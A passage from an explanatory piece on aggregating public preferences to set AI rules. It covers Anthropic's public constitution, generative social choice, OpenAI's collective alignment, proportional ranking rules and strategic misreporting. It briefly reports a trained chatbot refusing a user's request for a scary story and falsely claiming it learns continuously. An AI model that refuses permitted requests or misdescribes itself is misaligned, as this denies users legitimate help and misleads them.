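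About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity, balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid. It lacks Anthropic's principles on medical advice, suitability for children and respect for non-Western audiences. Two of the organisers' examples covered professional advice and non-Western perspectives, but neither appears in the final text.

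Anthropic trained two small models the same way but with different constitutions. Early versions of both were annoying, and might answer "hey" by apologising for their earlier harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. Participants did not vote on this weighting, although it had a large effect on how the chatbot behaved.

The researchers tested both models on knowledge and mathematics, and had people chat with two models at once and choose the better response. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

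| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The models were about equally capable and helpful. The paper reports a barely statistically significant gap in harmlessness, while the blog post reports no significant difference. Either way, the gap is small, since a 22-point lead means people would prefer the leading model about 53% of the time.

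The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers asked questions that didn't contain enough information to answer and checked whether the models fell back on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including race, sex and age, but especially disability. The models differed only in their constitutions, so the text is the likely cause. But an employee who added the same principles on disability and objectivity might have got the same result.

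The researchers compared the models' answers to political questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to every group's than the other model's were, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. This may also explain part of its lower bias score, since declining to guess is correct when a question can't be answered.

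### A model interprets the principles

None of these tests measured whether the chatbot followed the public's principles, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to do so. Instead, they give examples of responses that seem to reflect the principles. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, which fits the public's emphasis on facts. The other model declined to take a view.

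Other examples are less reassuring. One principle favours the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to tell a very scary story when a user asked for one. People who wanted a less scary chatbot may not have meant it to refuse such requests. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked if it could learn new things, the public model answered that it was designed to learn continuously, whereas the other model correctly answered that its training had fixed its knowledge. The principle about learning apparently made the chatbot less truthful, although several other principles call for truthfulness. Participants had no chance to say which principles should take priority.

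*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model to a judge. When several readings of a rule fit a new case, the judge has to use other values to choose between them. A chatbot's other values come from the rest of its training, which the participants didn't vote on.

Some principles are also harder to train into a model than others. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model on Anthropic's 58 principles and had another model judge whether its responses fitted each principle better than the original model's. The trained model won about 63% of the comparisons on avoiding aggression, but only about 25% on putting humanity first. It won 45.5% across all the principles, so by this measure training made it slightly worse at following its constitution. It did best on specific principles about what to avoid and worst on positive, abstract ones.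 Larger models trained by the full method may do better, but the result is a concern because more than half of the public's principles are positive.

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) object in *Chain of Alignment* that a vague principle gives power back to the model. Their example, which appears in the public constitution, is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". This leaves the model to decide which qualities are good, the kind of question the public was supposed to settle.

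In Konya and colleagues' own method, about 600 Americans helped draft and then vote on objectives for how a chatbot should handle mental health questions, and seven mental health experts refined the objectives and wrote specific rules to achieve them. Support for each final set of objectives was between 96% and 98% overall, and at least 92% in every segment of the public examined, including age groups, religions and political parties. A language model then scored 65 responses against the rules, and its scores correlated strongly with the experts' own ratings (0.84). Specific rules make the chatbot's behaviour more predictable than a vague principle does. But the experts decide how to pursue each objective, and disagreements can come up again at that stage. Konya and colleagues also acknowledge that their objectives cover only common ground.

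### What consensus leaves out

Selecting principles by consensus leaves out the questions on which people most need a decision. Participants were divided on the statements that a chatbot should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, so neither made it into the constitution. The chatbot still has to answer questions about taxes and vaccination, and where the constitution gives no direction, its answers depend on its earlier training and the company's other choices. The principles that did make it in are often ones the company had already adopted, so it could consult the public without giving up much control.

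The reply is that one set of rules applies to everyone. If 55% of participants wanted the chatbot to promote individual liberty, that would be a poor reason to have it argue for liberty with the other 45%. Requiring both groups to agree stops either from putting its politics into the shared rules. Huang and colleagues add that people are less likely to reject principles both groups support.

The reply works well for rules that would impose one side's values on the other, but it doesn't show that leaving a subject out is neutral. A chatbot that always presents both sides also follows a policy, and people can disagree about when it makes sense. At a minimum, a company that filters for consensus should publish what it left out and say who decides those questions. Anthropic did publish the votes and some of the rejected statements.

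### Statements that represent each group

Another approach keeps the disagreements and represents them in proportion. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a slate, a small set of statements in which each statement represents an equal share of the participants. Here, as in virtual democracy, the model predicts individual preferences. It uses what each person has written to estimate how they would rate any new statement.

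For $n$ people and $k$ statements, the procedure is:

1. The language model writes a statement that $n/k$ of the people will rate as highly as possible, judged by the lowest rating among them.
2. The process assigns the statement to the $n/k$ people who like it most and sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the remaining people until there are $k$ statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that this gives balanced justified representation. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be person $i$'s rating of statement $\alpha$, and $\omega(i)$ the statement assigned to that person. The guarantee is that there is no group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ such that

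$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad\text{for every } i \in S.$$

For example, with 100 people and five statements, whenever 20 people would all rate the same possible statement "excellent", at least one of them gets a statement he or she rates that highly.

To see why, suppose such a group was left out, and consider its first member to be assigned a statement. The whole group was still unassigned at that point, so the model could have written $\alpha$, which $n/k$ people rate at least $\theta$. It chose the statement for which this minimum rating was highest, so everyone assigned that statement, including the first member, rates it at least $\theta$. This contradicts the assumption.

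The guarantee is modest, because one satisfied member is enough to rule out a complaint from the whole group. It also assumes that the language model predicts every rating perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. Real models don't, so Fish and colleagues tested the process on American opinions about abortion in August 2024, using GPT-4o.

The researchers asked 100 people to write about their views and rate five example statements. When one rating was held back, the model's prediction of it was off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. These predictions were better than most in the budget studies, probably because each person had written at length about the exact subject.

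The process produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported it in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated these five statements and another five that GPT-4o wrote when it was simply given everyone's answers and asked for a slate. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so as to maximise the average rating.

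| Result for the second sample | New process | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 people | 78 people |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 people | 9 people |

A group shares a complaint if all its members would give a higher rating to the same statement from the other slate. Breaking the guarantee would take 20 such people, so both slates passed this check, although an unwritten statement might have exposed a violation. The improvement over simply asking GPT-4o is fairly small. Abortion may also be an easy subject, since most people's views are close to one of a few familiar positions.

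Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) address imperfect predictions in a later paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*. They prove a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as the model's errors grow, so a group must be larger, and its members' possible gain bigger, before it is sure of representation. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If 50 people share a 100-word slate, a 20-word statement needs the support of at least 10 of them. On drug reviews and a Polis discussion about improving a city, their program outperformed four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

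For chatbot rules, a slate is more useful as a description of public opinion than as a constitution. According to Boehmer and colleagues, an earlier pilot summarised Americans' views on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. A company could use this summary to learn which positions exist and how common each is. But if two statements on the slate contradict each other, a chatbot can't follow both, so someone still has to choose between them or let users pick.

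### Public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT are in a document called the Model Spec, first published in 2024. For the company's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. This method is closer to the Pittsburgh comparisons than to the votes on Polis, and participants could see what behaviour they were supporting.

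OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec itself.

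Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal review accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience. Participants supported allowing political content tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI didn't adopt this change because of the risk of mass manipulation. They also supported allowing erotica for adults, which OpenAI postponed for more research.

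Such a review is reasonable because someone comparing four responses can't see what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. But it means the participants only advised the company, which made the decisions. OpenAI didn't show the participants the final proposals to check that it had understood them. It also looked only for preferences that people shared, so its method has the same gap as Anthropic's. OpenAI says future work could produce several default settings for different perspectives, which would give people on each side of a disagreement something they could accept.

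Anthropic treated the public constitution as an experiment and kept using its own text for Claude. The project had a small direct effect on Claude, in that Anthropic added a principle from it on respect for disability rights in 2024. The company published a new constitution in January 2026 and doesn't appear to have put any of it to a public vote.

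## How much say a minority gets over many decisions

A majority that always agrees can win every decision, and the methods in the six cases differ in how well they protect everyone else. Suppose 70% of stakeholders rank every set of options one way and the other 30% rank it in reverse. If every model has one vote, Pittsburgh's Borda count returns the majority's ranking every time. Averaging the weight vectors, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for self-driving cars, gives the same result, because the minority's weights cancel only part of the majority's. The pooled kidney-exchange scores would also follow the majority, though they only break ties.

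Participants in the lung exercise could not disagree this completely, because nobody could give a goal a negative weight. Equal shares, the rule Aarau used for its budget, lets 30% of the voters direct about 30% of the money. The consensus test for chatbot rules can let a 30% group block rules, but not adopt its own over the majority's objections.

### Defining a proportional share

A batch is the set of options that a system ranks together. With $m$ options, it contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. For a group $i$ that makes up a share $\alpha_i$ of the stakeholders, let $A_i$ be the fraction of pairs that the policy puts in the order the group prefers. Proportionality requires $A_i/\alpha_i$ to be at least 1. Baharav and colleagues measure this in two ways:

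$$\text{long-run level} = \min_i \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{A_i}{\alpha_i}\right], \qquad \text{per-batch level} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\min_i \frac{A_i}{\alpha_i}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many batches. The long-run level belongs to the group that does worst overall. The per-batch level takes whichever group does worst in each batch and averages those results. If two equal groups always disagree and the system follows them on alternate days, the long-run level is 1 but the per-batch level is 0.

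Both measures include pairs that everyone agrees on, so the requirement is easier to meet. If two groups agree on half of all pairs, a policy that always follows the majority still matches the minority on that half. A stricter test for two groups is whether the minority wins its share of the disputed pairs.

### The angle between two people's priorities

Whether someone prefers option $x$ to option $z$ depends on the sign of $\beta\cdot(x-z)$, so only the direction of the difference $x-z$ matters, not its size. For two people whose vectors are $a$ degrees apart, the directions on which they disagree form two wedges, each $a$ degrees wide, out of a full circle of 360. If the features are symmetric, meaning that two random options are equally likely to differ in any direction, then

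$$\Pr[\text{same order}] = 1-\frac{2a}{360} = 1-\frac{a}{180}.$$

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, proved this formula and used it to study averaging.

Suppose each food recipient has two features, its size and its clients' need, both measured from the average. Seven in ten stakeholders rank recipients by size alone, largest first, so their weight vector is (1, 0). The other three in ten care most about need but also prefer smaller organisations, so their weight vector is (−0.5, 0.87). The two vectors are 120 degrees apart, so the groups disagree on two thirds of all pairs of recipients.

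The average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.55, 0.26). This vector lies between the two groups' vectors, about 25 degrees from the majority's and 95 from the minority's, so it matches the minority's preference on 25/120, or 21%, of the disputed pairs. If the groups were 170 degrees apart, the average would be only 7 degrees from the majority's vector, and the minority would win about 4% of disputes. Feffer and colleagues found that averaging gives a minority less than its share even when everyone reports their priorities honestly, and that the shortfall grows with the angle.

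Taking the median of each weight would be worse. The majority's weight is the median for every feature, so the minority would win no disputes. Drawing one stakeholder at random for each decision and following their model would give the minority 30% of disputes on average. But Feffer and colleagues cite economists' objections that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who wasn't drawn.

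Two people's preference vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart only if they disagree about whether some feature should count for or against an option. If everyone wants needier and closer recipients to rank higher, and they differ only about how much each feature matters, the angle is at most 90 degrees and averaging gives a 30% minority its way in at least 26% of disputes. So averaging is mainly a concern when stakeholders want a feature to count in opposite directions, for example when some want large organisations first and others want them last.

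### The angular mean

Baharav and colleagues propose replacing the plain average with the angular mean, the vector of length 1 that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's vectors:

$$\beta_{\text{ang}} = \arg\min_{\|\beta\|=1} \sum_i \alpha_i\,\angle(\beta,\beta_i)^2 .$$

In the example, a vector $t$ degrees from the majority's and $120-t$ degrees from the minority's has a weighted sum of squared angles of $0.7t^2+0.3(120-t)^2$. This is smallest at $t = 0.3\times120 = 36$, so the minority wins 36/120 of the disputed pairs, or exactly 30%. The same calculation gives 30% for any angle below 180 degrees between the two groups' vectors.

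The new weights are about (0.81, 0.59). A recipient one unit smaller than another has to be 2.1 units needier to rank above it under the plain average, but only 1.4 units needier under the angular mean. A plain average would produce the same policy if the minority counted as 37% of the stakeholders instead of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Disputes the 30% minority wins: average | Disputes it wins: angular mean | Agreement on all pairs: average | Agreement on all pairs: angular mean |
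|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | 30% | 76% | 77% |
| 90° | 26% | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| 120° | 21% | 30% | 47% | 53% |
| 150° | 13% | 30% | 27% | 42% |
| 170° | 4% | 30% | 10% | 34% |

When all pairs count, the average violates proportionality only in the last two rows, where the minority's agreement drops below 30%.

With symmetric features, Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean meets the long-run requirement for any number of groups. By the angle formula, a group gets its share if the joint vector is no more than $180(1-\alpha_i)$ degrees from its own. Suppose the angular mean were further away, at $l$ degrees. Rotate it by $360\alpha_i$ degrees directly away from the group's vector, so that it comes round towards that vector from the other side. The weighted sum of squared angles then changes by at most

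$$720\,\alpha_i\,\big(180(1-\alpha_i)-l\big),$$

which is negative. The original vector therefore did not minimise the sum, a contradiction. The bound relies on two facts: a tiny rotation can't improve on the minimum, and the third side of a triangle on a sphere is no longer than in a flat triangle with the same two sides and angle.

The guarantee is weak for small groups. A group with 5% of the stakeholders is guaranteed to agree with the policy on only 5% of pairs, although a coin toss would match its preferences half the time. With three or more groups, there is also no guarantee about disputed pairs.

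Real features are seldom symmetric. Neighbourhood income and poverty rates are correlated, for example, so recipients differ in some directions far more often than in others. Baharav and colleagues suggest that percentile scores on independent features satisfy the symmetry assumption, but they do so only roughly, because such scores fill a cube rather than a sphere. In their simulations with asymmetric options, the angular mean stayed proportional on the real stakeholders' models. An organisation can check whether its own policy is proportional by counting how often it agrees with each group on past decisions.

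The angular mean can also give surprising weights. When the two groups are 170 degrees apart, with the majority at (1, 0) and the minority at (−0.98, 0.17), the mean is about (0.63, 0.78). It puts more weight on need than on size, even though the majority ignores need and the minority hardly considers it. The groups' views on size nearly cancel out, so many of their disputes are decided by need, and both groups may find the result closer to a random choice than to a compromise.

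### Fairness within one batch

No fixed linear formula can guarantee a per-batch level of 1. Suppose two groups have exactly opposite weights and all the options in a batch lie almost on a straight line in feature space. Any linear formula then ranks the options from one end of the line to the other, so one group gets every pair. Baharav and colleagues prove that, for some electorates, such batches always keep the per-batch level below 1, even when every group's share is a whole number of pairs.

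The problem shrinks as batches grow. For any distribution of options and any fixed linear formula, with $n$ groups of which the smallest has share $\alpha_{\min}$, the per-batch level falls short of the long-run level by at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2\lfloor m/2\rfloor}} .$$

With symmetric features and groups of 70% and 30%, the angular mean's per-batch level is therefore at least 0.86 in a batch of 380 options, the number of recipients in the Pittsburgh simulation. For a batch of ten options, the lower bound is only 0.12.

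A rule that isn't limited to a fixed formula can do better. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) introduces Proportional Sequential Borda, which puts the Borda winner first, removes it, and reduces each group's voting weight in proportion to how much the group contributed to the winner's score. It repeats these steps until every option is ranked. Because of the reductions, groups that influenced the early places have less influence over the later ones. In every batch, each group whose members have identical rankings agrees with the output ranking on at least its share of the pairs, rounded down.

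In one of Lederer's examples, a group with 10% of the weight is entitled to have the combined ranking agree with its own on two of the 21 pairs among seven options. Kemeny's rule returns the exact reverse of the group's ranking, while Proportional Sequential Borda agrees with the group on four pairs. The guarantee doesn't cover people whose rankings are similar but not identical, so Lederer also gives a more complicated version that does.

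All these guarantees concern whole rankings, but a food donation goes only to the recipient at the top. A group could get its share of pairs mostly in the middle of the list, where they don't affect who gets the donation. Baharav and colleagues leave tasks other than ranking to future work.

### Rules that remember past decisions

Chandak and colleagues count decisions instead of pairs. In each round, every voter (or preference model) approves one or more options, and the system picks one. One of their rules, Sequential Phragmén, gives each decision a load of 1 that its supporters share. It picks the option that minimizes the highest total load, across rounds, of any supporter who takes a share, which favours voters who have won little so far.

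For example, suppose seven stakeholders always want one option and three always want another. A win adds 1/7 to the total of each of the seven or 1/3 to the total of each of the three, and the group whose members would have the lower total wins the round. The seven win the first two rounds, because their totals would be 1/7 and then 2/7, both less than 1/3. A third win would raise their totals to 3/7, so the three win the third round. After ten rounds, the seven have won seven times and the three have won three times.

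Chandak and colleagues prove that if an $\alpha$ share of voters can agree on an option in a $\beta$ share of the rounds, then in an $\alpha\beta$ share of all rounds, rounded down, at least one member of the group approves the decision. Nobody has to define the groups in advance. However, it may be a different member each time, so each person can get less than the group's share. Proportional Approval Voting guarantees that at least one member personally approves that many decisions, but it requires everyone's preferences for all rounds in advance. A version of equal shares requires only the number of rounds in advance, but its guarantee covers only groups that agree in every round.

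These rules suit food donations better than organ waiting lists. A pantry that loses today can win next week, and a charity can explain that different priorities take turns. But a patient waiting for an organ may not survive until the next turn, and two patients with identical records could get different ranks on different days because of who won earlier decisions. The angular mean treats identical records the same way, and anyone can read its weights.

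### Tests on the three datasets

Baharav and colleagues compared the rules on preference models for 19 of the Pittsburgh stakeholders, 404 people in the kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues, and 137 countries in the Moral Machine data. The average angle between two models was 62 degrees in the food data, 57 in the kidney data and 21 in the Moral Machine data. All the rules easily met the proportionality requirement, and the average and the angular mean were at most 1.2 degrees apart.

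People therefore agreed enough that the choice of rule didn't matter, but not strongly. By the angle formula, models 62 degrees apart order only 66% of pairs the same way. The angle for Moral Machine is small partly because each country has a single model, which hides disagreement within the country.

The rules differed only when the researchers increased disagreement, first by keeping only the two features in each dataset that produced the widest spread of angles. The table gives the long-run level with ten options per batch.

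| Two-feature data | Average | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The average failed on two of the three datasets, while the angular mean passed on all three. But each person in the kidney data is entitled to only one pair in 404, so the angular mean's level of 3.3 means that the worst-off person agreed with less than 1% of pairs. Under Proportional Sequential Borda, the worst-off person agreed with 19%. Per-batch levels were lower, at 2.1 for the angular mean and 66 for Proportional Sequential Borda.

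The researchers then selected small groups of people with sharply opposed views. The average and the ordinary Borda count often fell below 1, while the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda stayed well above it. This supports the theory but doesn't show that real stakeholders are so divided. The two Moral Machine features were the numbers of large women and male executives among the victims. Probably few people have firm views on either, so some of the disagreement may be noise in the fitted weights.

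Chandak and colleagues separately tested models of 197 countries on 100 decisions they had designed to be divisive. In 84% of rounds, a single model fitted to equal numbers of answers from every country picked the option that was the first choice of the largest number of countries. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly among countries. Pooling balanced data therefore mostly favoured the most popular choice rather than blending the countries' views in proportion.

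### When a proportional share is the wrong aim

Proportionality lowers total agreement. In the 120-degree example, a policy that always follows the majority agrees with stakeholders on 80% of pairs on average, compared with 72% for the angular mean. At 170 degrees, the figures are 72% and 60%. Lederer accepts that following the majority is desirable in some elections. The case for sharing decisions is stronger when they are repeated, but only if people differ in their values.

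If a minority is wrong about which patients are likely to reject a kidney, letting it decide 30% of the disputed cases adds mistakes, and better evidence would help more than a fairer rule.

A minority's values can also be harmful. The two most divisive features in the kidney data were past alcoholism and criminal records. If some people want patients with a criminal record to come last, a proportional rule gives them a share of the decisions about who gets a transplant. An organisation can prevent this by leaving out the feature, as the Pittsburgh researchers left out addresses. Proportionality then applies only to disagreements the organisation considers legitimate, so its choice of features matters even more. Proportionality offers little protection against a majority with harmful values, because the majority still gets most of the decisions.

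A proportional say is also different from a fair share of the goods. Suppose 70% of stakeholders speak for pantries whose clients are going hungry and 30% for clubs that want free snacks. Giving the clubs' supporters 30% of the disputed donations would be proportional but hard to defend. If the pantries' supporters were the 30%, their proportional share could be too small. Chandak and colleagues suggest letting voters say which decisions matter most to them, since some may be critical to a minority. That would help a group with a few urgent needs, but the organisers would again have to compare how strongly people feel.

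## How participants and organisers can manipulate the result

The guarantees for minorities hold only if the preference models are accurate. People who know how the organisers will combine the models can sometimes get a better result by giving false answers. The organisers can also change the result, even when every stakeholder is honest.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can never help you. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) describes a theorem about larger sets of options, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1973 and 1975. If there are at least three options, any of them can win, and voters may hold any ranking, then the only strategyproof rule that picks a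 winner without using chance is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite.

The theorem shows that, under any other rule, some voter would gain by lying in some election, but it does not show how often this would happen.

Lying is also less flexible when people submit models instead of ballots. A stakeholder who wants School to get today's donation can't misreport his preferences for that donation alone. He has to answer as someone with different priorities would, and the resulting model is used for every later donation too. This deters lies that help only once, but it does little to deter people who always want to move the policy in the same direction, because one exaggeration can help them repeatedly.

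### Exaggerated weights

In the first delivery example, School's three supporters weight need at 0.2 and closeness at 0.8, and Shelter's two supporters weight them at 0.6 and 0.4. School wins if the organisers average the honest weights. Shelter's supporters can change the result by claiming that only need counts, and School's supporters can respond by claiming that only closeness counts.

| Reports | Average weights (need, closeness) | School | Shelter | Pantry |
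|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.36, 0.64 | **6.40** | 5.72 | 3.60 |
| Shelter's supporters exaggerate | 0.52, 0.48 | 4.80 | **6.04** | 5.20 |
| Both groups exaggerate | 0.40, 0.60 | **6.00** | 5.80 | 4.00 |

The school gets the donation back, but all five models are now false, and their average differs from the one honest models would give. If the next choice is between a recipient that is five points needier and one that is three points closer, the needier one wins under the false weights, although the closer one would win under honest weights.

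One of Shelter's supporters can make it win without help from the others. If that supporter claims that only need counts, the average weight on need rises to 0.44 and Shelter wins by 5.88 to 5.60.

The damage would be worse without limits on the weights. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that a single participant can move an average anywhere. One of Shelter's supporters could report weights of 1.8 for need and −0.8 for closeness, which still sum to one. The average would then be exactly 0.6 for need and 0.4 for closeness, that supporter's true priorities.

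Under a Borda count, Shelter wins when everyone is honest, so School's supporters have a reason to lie. If at least two of them rank Shelter last, School wins. But a linear model whose weights are all zero or higher can't rank Shelter last. Shelter is at least as good on both features as the midpoint between Pantry and School, so its score can never be lower than both of theirs. To rank it last, a stakeholder would need weights such as −1 for need and −0.8 for closeness, which would lower a recipient's rank for being needy or nearby.

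Limits on participants' preference models can block a lie that would work if participants could submit any ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that voters may submit any ranking. But the protection depends on the options, because with a different set, an acceptable model might produce the ranking the liar needs. Organisers also can't fairly ban negative weights on a feature such as size, because some people honestly count size against a recipient.

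Stakeholders who answer comparisons instead of writing down weights can still exaggerate a preference by choosing the same option every time they see a given comparison. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this can also benefit them under pooling, when a system chooses between two options at random with the probabilities that the pooled model predicts. If the survey questions match the later decisions, anyone can gain by answering as if they felt more strongly. The incentive disappears once everyone answers with complete consistency, because nobody can then appear more certain.

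### When both groups lie

Feffer and colleagues analysed this kind of exaggeration as a game between a majority and a minority. Each group reports a weight vector of length 1, and the organisers average the two vectors, weighted by group size. Each group wants the average to point as closely as possible in the direction of its true vector. An equilibrium is a pair of reports in which neither group can get a better result by changing only its own report.

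Take the earlier example in which 70% of stakeholders rank recipients by size alone, with weights of (1, 0) for size and need. The other 30% have weights of (−0.5, 0.87), 120 degrees away. At the equilibrium, the minority claims that only need counts and reports (0, 1). The majority, which doesn't care about need at all, claims that need should count against a recipient and reports (0.90, −0.43). The average is

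$$0.7\,(0.90,\,-0.43) + 0.3\,(0,\,1) \approx (0.63,\,0),$$

which points in the same direction as the majority's true vector. The majority wins every dispute, whereas the minority would win 21% of them if everyone were honest.

This happens at every equilibrium. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that cancels the minority's pull and brings the average back to its own true vector, so it has no reason to accept any other result. The majority could cancel an honest report too, so the minority's lying isn't the cause. In this example, the minority would gain almost nothing by lying even if the majority were honest. Its honest report would turn the average 25.3 degrees away from the majority's vector, and its best lie would turn it 25.4 degrees.

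An equilibrium doesn't always exist. If the minority's share is $\alpha$, it can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most $\arcsin(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. Feffer and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium exactly when the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than

$$180^\circ - \arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Whatever the majority reports, a minority can bring the average within a certain angle of its own true vector. This angle is about 155 degrees for a 30% minority, 174 for a 10% minority and 125 for a 45% minority. If the two groups' true vectors are further apart than this, at least one group always wants to change its report. The minority wants to when the average matches the majority's true vector, and the majority wants to when it doesn't.

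A minority also gains much more from being the only group that lies when the conflict is this sharp. When the groups are 170 degrees apart, a 30% minority can raise the share of disputes it wins from 4% to 15% by lying while the majority is honest.

Like the plain average, the angular mean can be manipulated by misreporting, because it guarantees a proportional share only with respect to the priorities people report. In the 120-degree example, the minority wins 30% of the disputes if everyone reports honestly. But the majority could win every dispute by reporting (0.62, −0.78), which is about 51 degrees from its true vector on the side away from the minority.

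The organisers could help prevent this by limiting the weights so that need can't count against a recipient. Under plain averaging, the majority would then gain nothing by misreporting its vector, and the minority would keep its 21%.

The game is purely theoretical and greatly simplified. It assumes that everyone in a group has the same priorities, that the features are symmetric, and that each group can work out its best reply to the other. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members needn't coordinate, since each could work out the best report alone. But members would have to know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups, and most survey participants would not know either.

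### Medians

Replacing the average with a median can remove the incentive to exaggerate. In the delivery example, the median weight on need is 0.2, because three of the five people report it. Shelter's supporters can raise their reports from 0.6 to 1 without changing the median. With two features and weights that sum to one, the median is strategyproof, because misreporting either leaves it unchanged or moves it further from the person's own value. The drawback is that School's three supporters set the weights regardless of what Shelter's supporters report.

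Adding features can create further problems. Suppose three stakeholders each put all their weight on a different feature. The median weight is then zero for all three features, so the formula gives every option a score of zero. An option that is better on every feature gets the same score as the others, although all three stakeholders would prefer it.

The median can also reward lying once there are three features. Let three stakeholders weight closeness, need and waiting time as follows.

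| | Closeness | Need | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Ana thinks closeness and need should count equally. She can't lower the weight on closeness, but she can raise the weight on need by falsely reporting (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The medians become (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), so the two count equally, and the angle between the result and her true weights shrinks from 6.4 degrees to 3.7.

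The usual proofs that the median is strategyproof avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about how far the resulting vector is from their ideal one. On that assumption, Gravin and Jia (2025) calculated in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$* that the median's total distance to everyone's ideal is always less than 1.55 times the smallest possible total, however many features there are. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) reports that, with two features, no other strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and doesn't use chance has a better worst case.

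But stakeholders care about which recipient gets the food, and that depends on the direction of the weight vector, not its length. If two features can each have a positive or negative weight, the possible directions form a circle. Gravin and Jia cite a proof that on a circle, any strategyproof rule that can produce every outcome is a dictatorship. If the weights can't be negative, the directions form only a quarter circle, where people's positions can be ordered as on a line, so a median works again.

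The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. Each participant in effect pulls on the result with the same force, however extreme their report. A colluding group can't move the result arbitrarily far if it includes less than half of the participants. But the geometric median isn't strategyproof, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the gain from lying has no upper limit in specially constructed cases. With many participants whose views are spread smoothly, the possible gain is limited, but it can be large when opinion is much more divided on one dimension than on the others. Participants then gain by exaggerating their position on the divisive dimension, which makes opinion look even more divided and encourages others to exaggerate too.

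The geometric median wouldn't help the 30% minority either. When more than half of the participants report the same vector, that vector is the geometric median.

### Nearly strategyproof learning

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that with $k$ participants, any exactly strategyproof method can end up delivering only $1/k$ of the greatest possible total benefit. With Pittsburgh's 23 models, that would be about 4%. This is much worse than Gravin and Jia's result because the 2025 paper allows any list of options, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The method then has to follow one participant or choose between the same two options every time, and both approaches can be terrible for nearly everyone.

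The bound describes the worst case, and most real decisions would be much less extreme. But ignoring manipulation can also lead to very bad results. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if a single participant falsely claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, an existing method that maximises average benefit can choose a policy with almost no benefit.

Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie. It works as follows.

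1. A program fits a weight vector to each participant's comparisons and works out a margin of error around it.
2. It computes the median of each weight for every combination of vectors within those margins.
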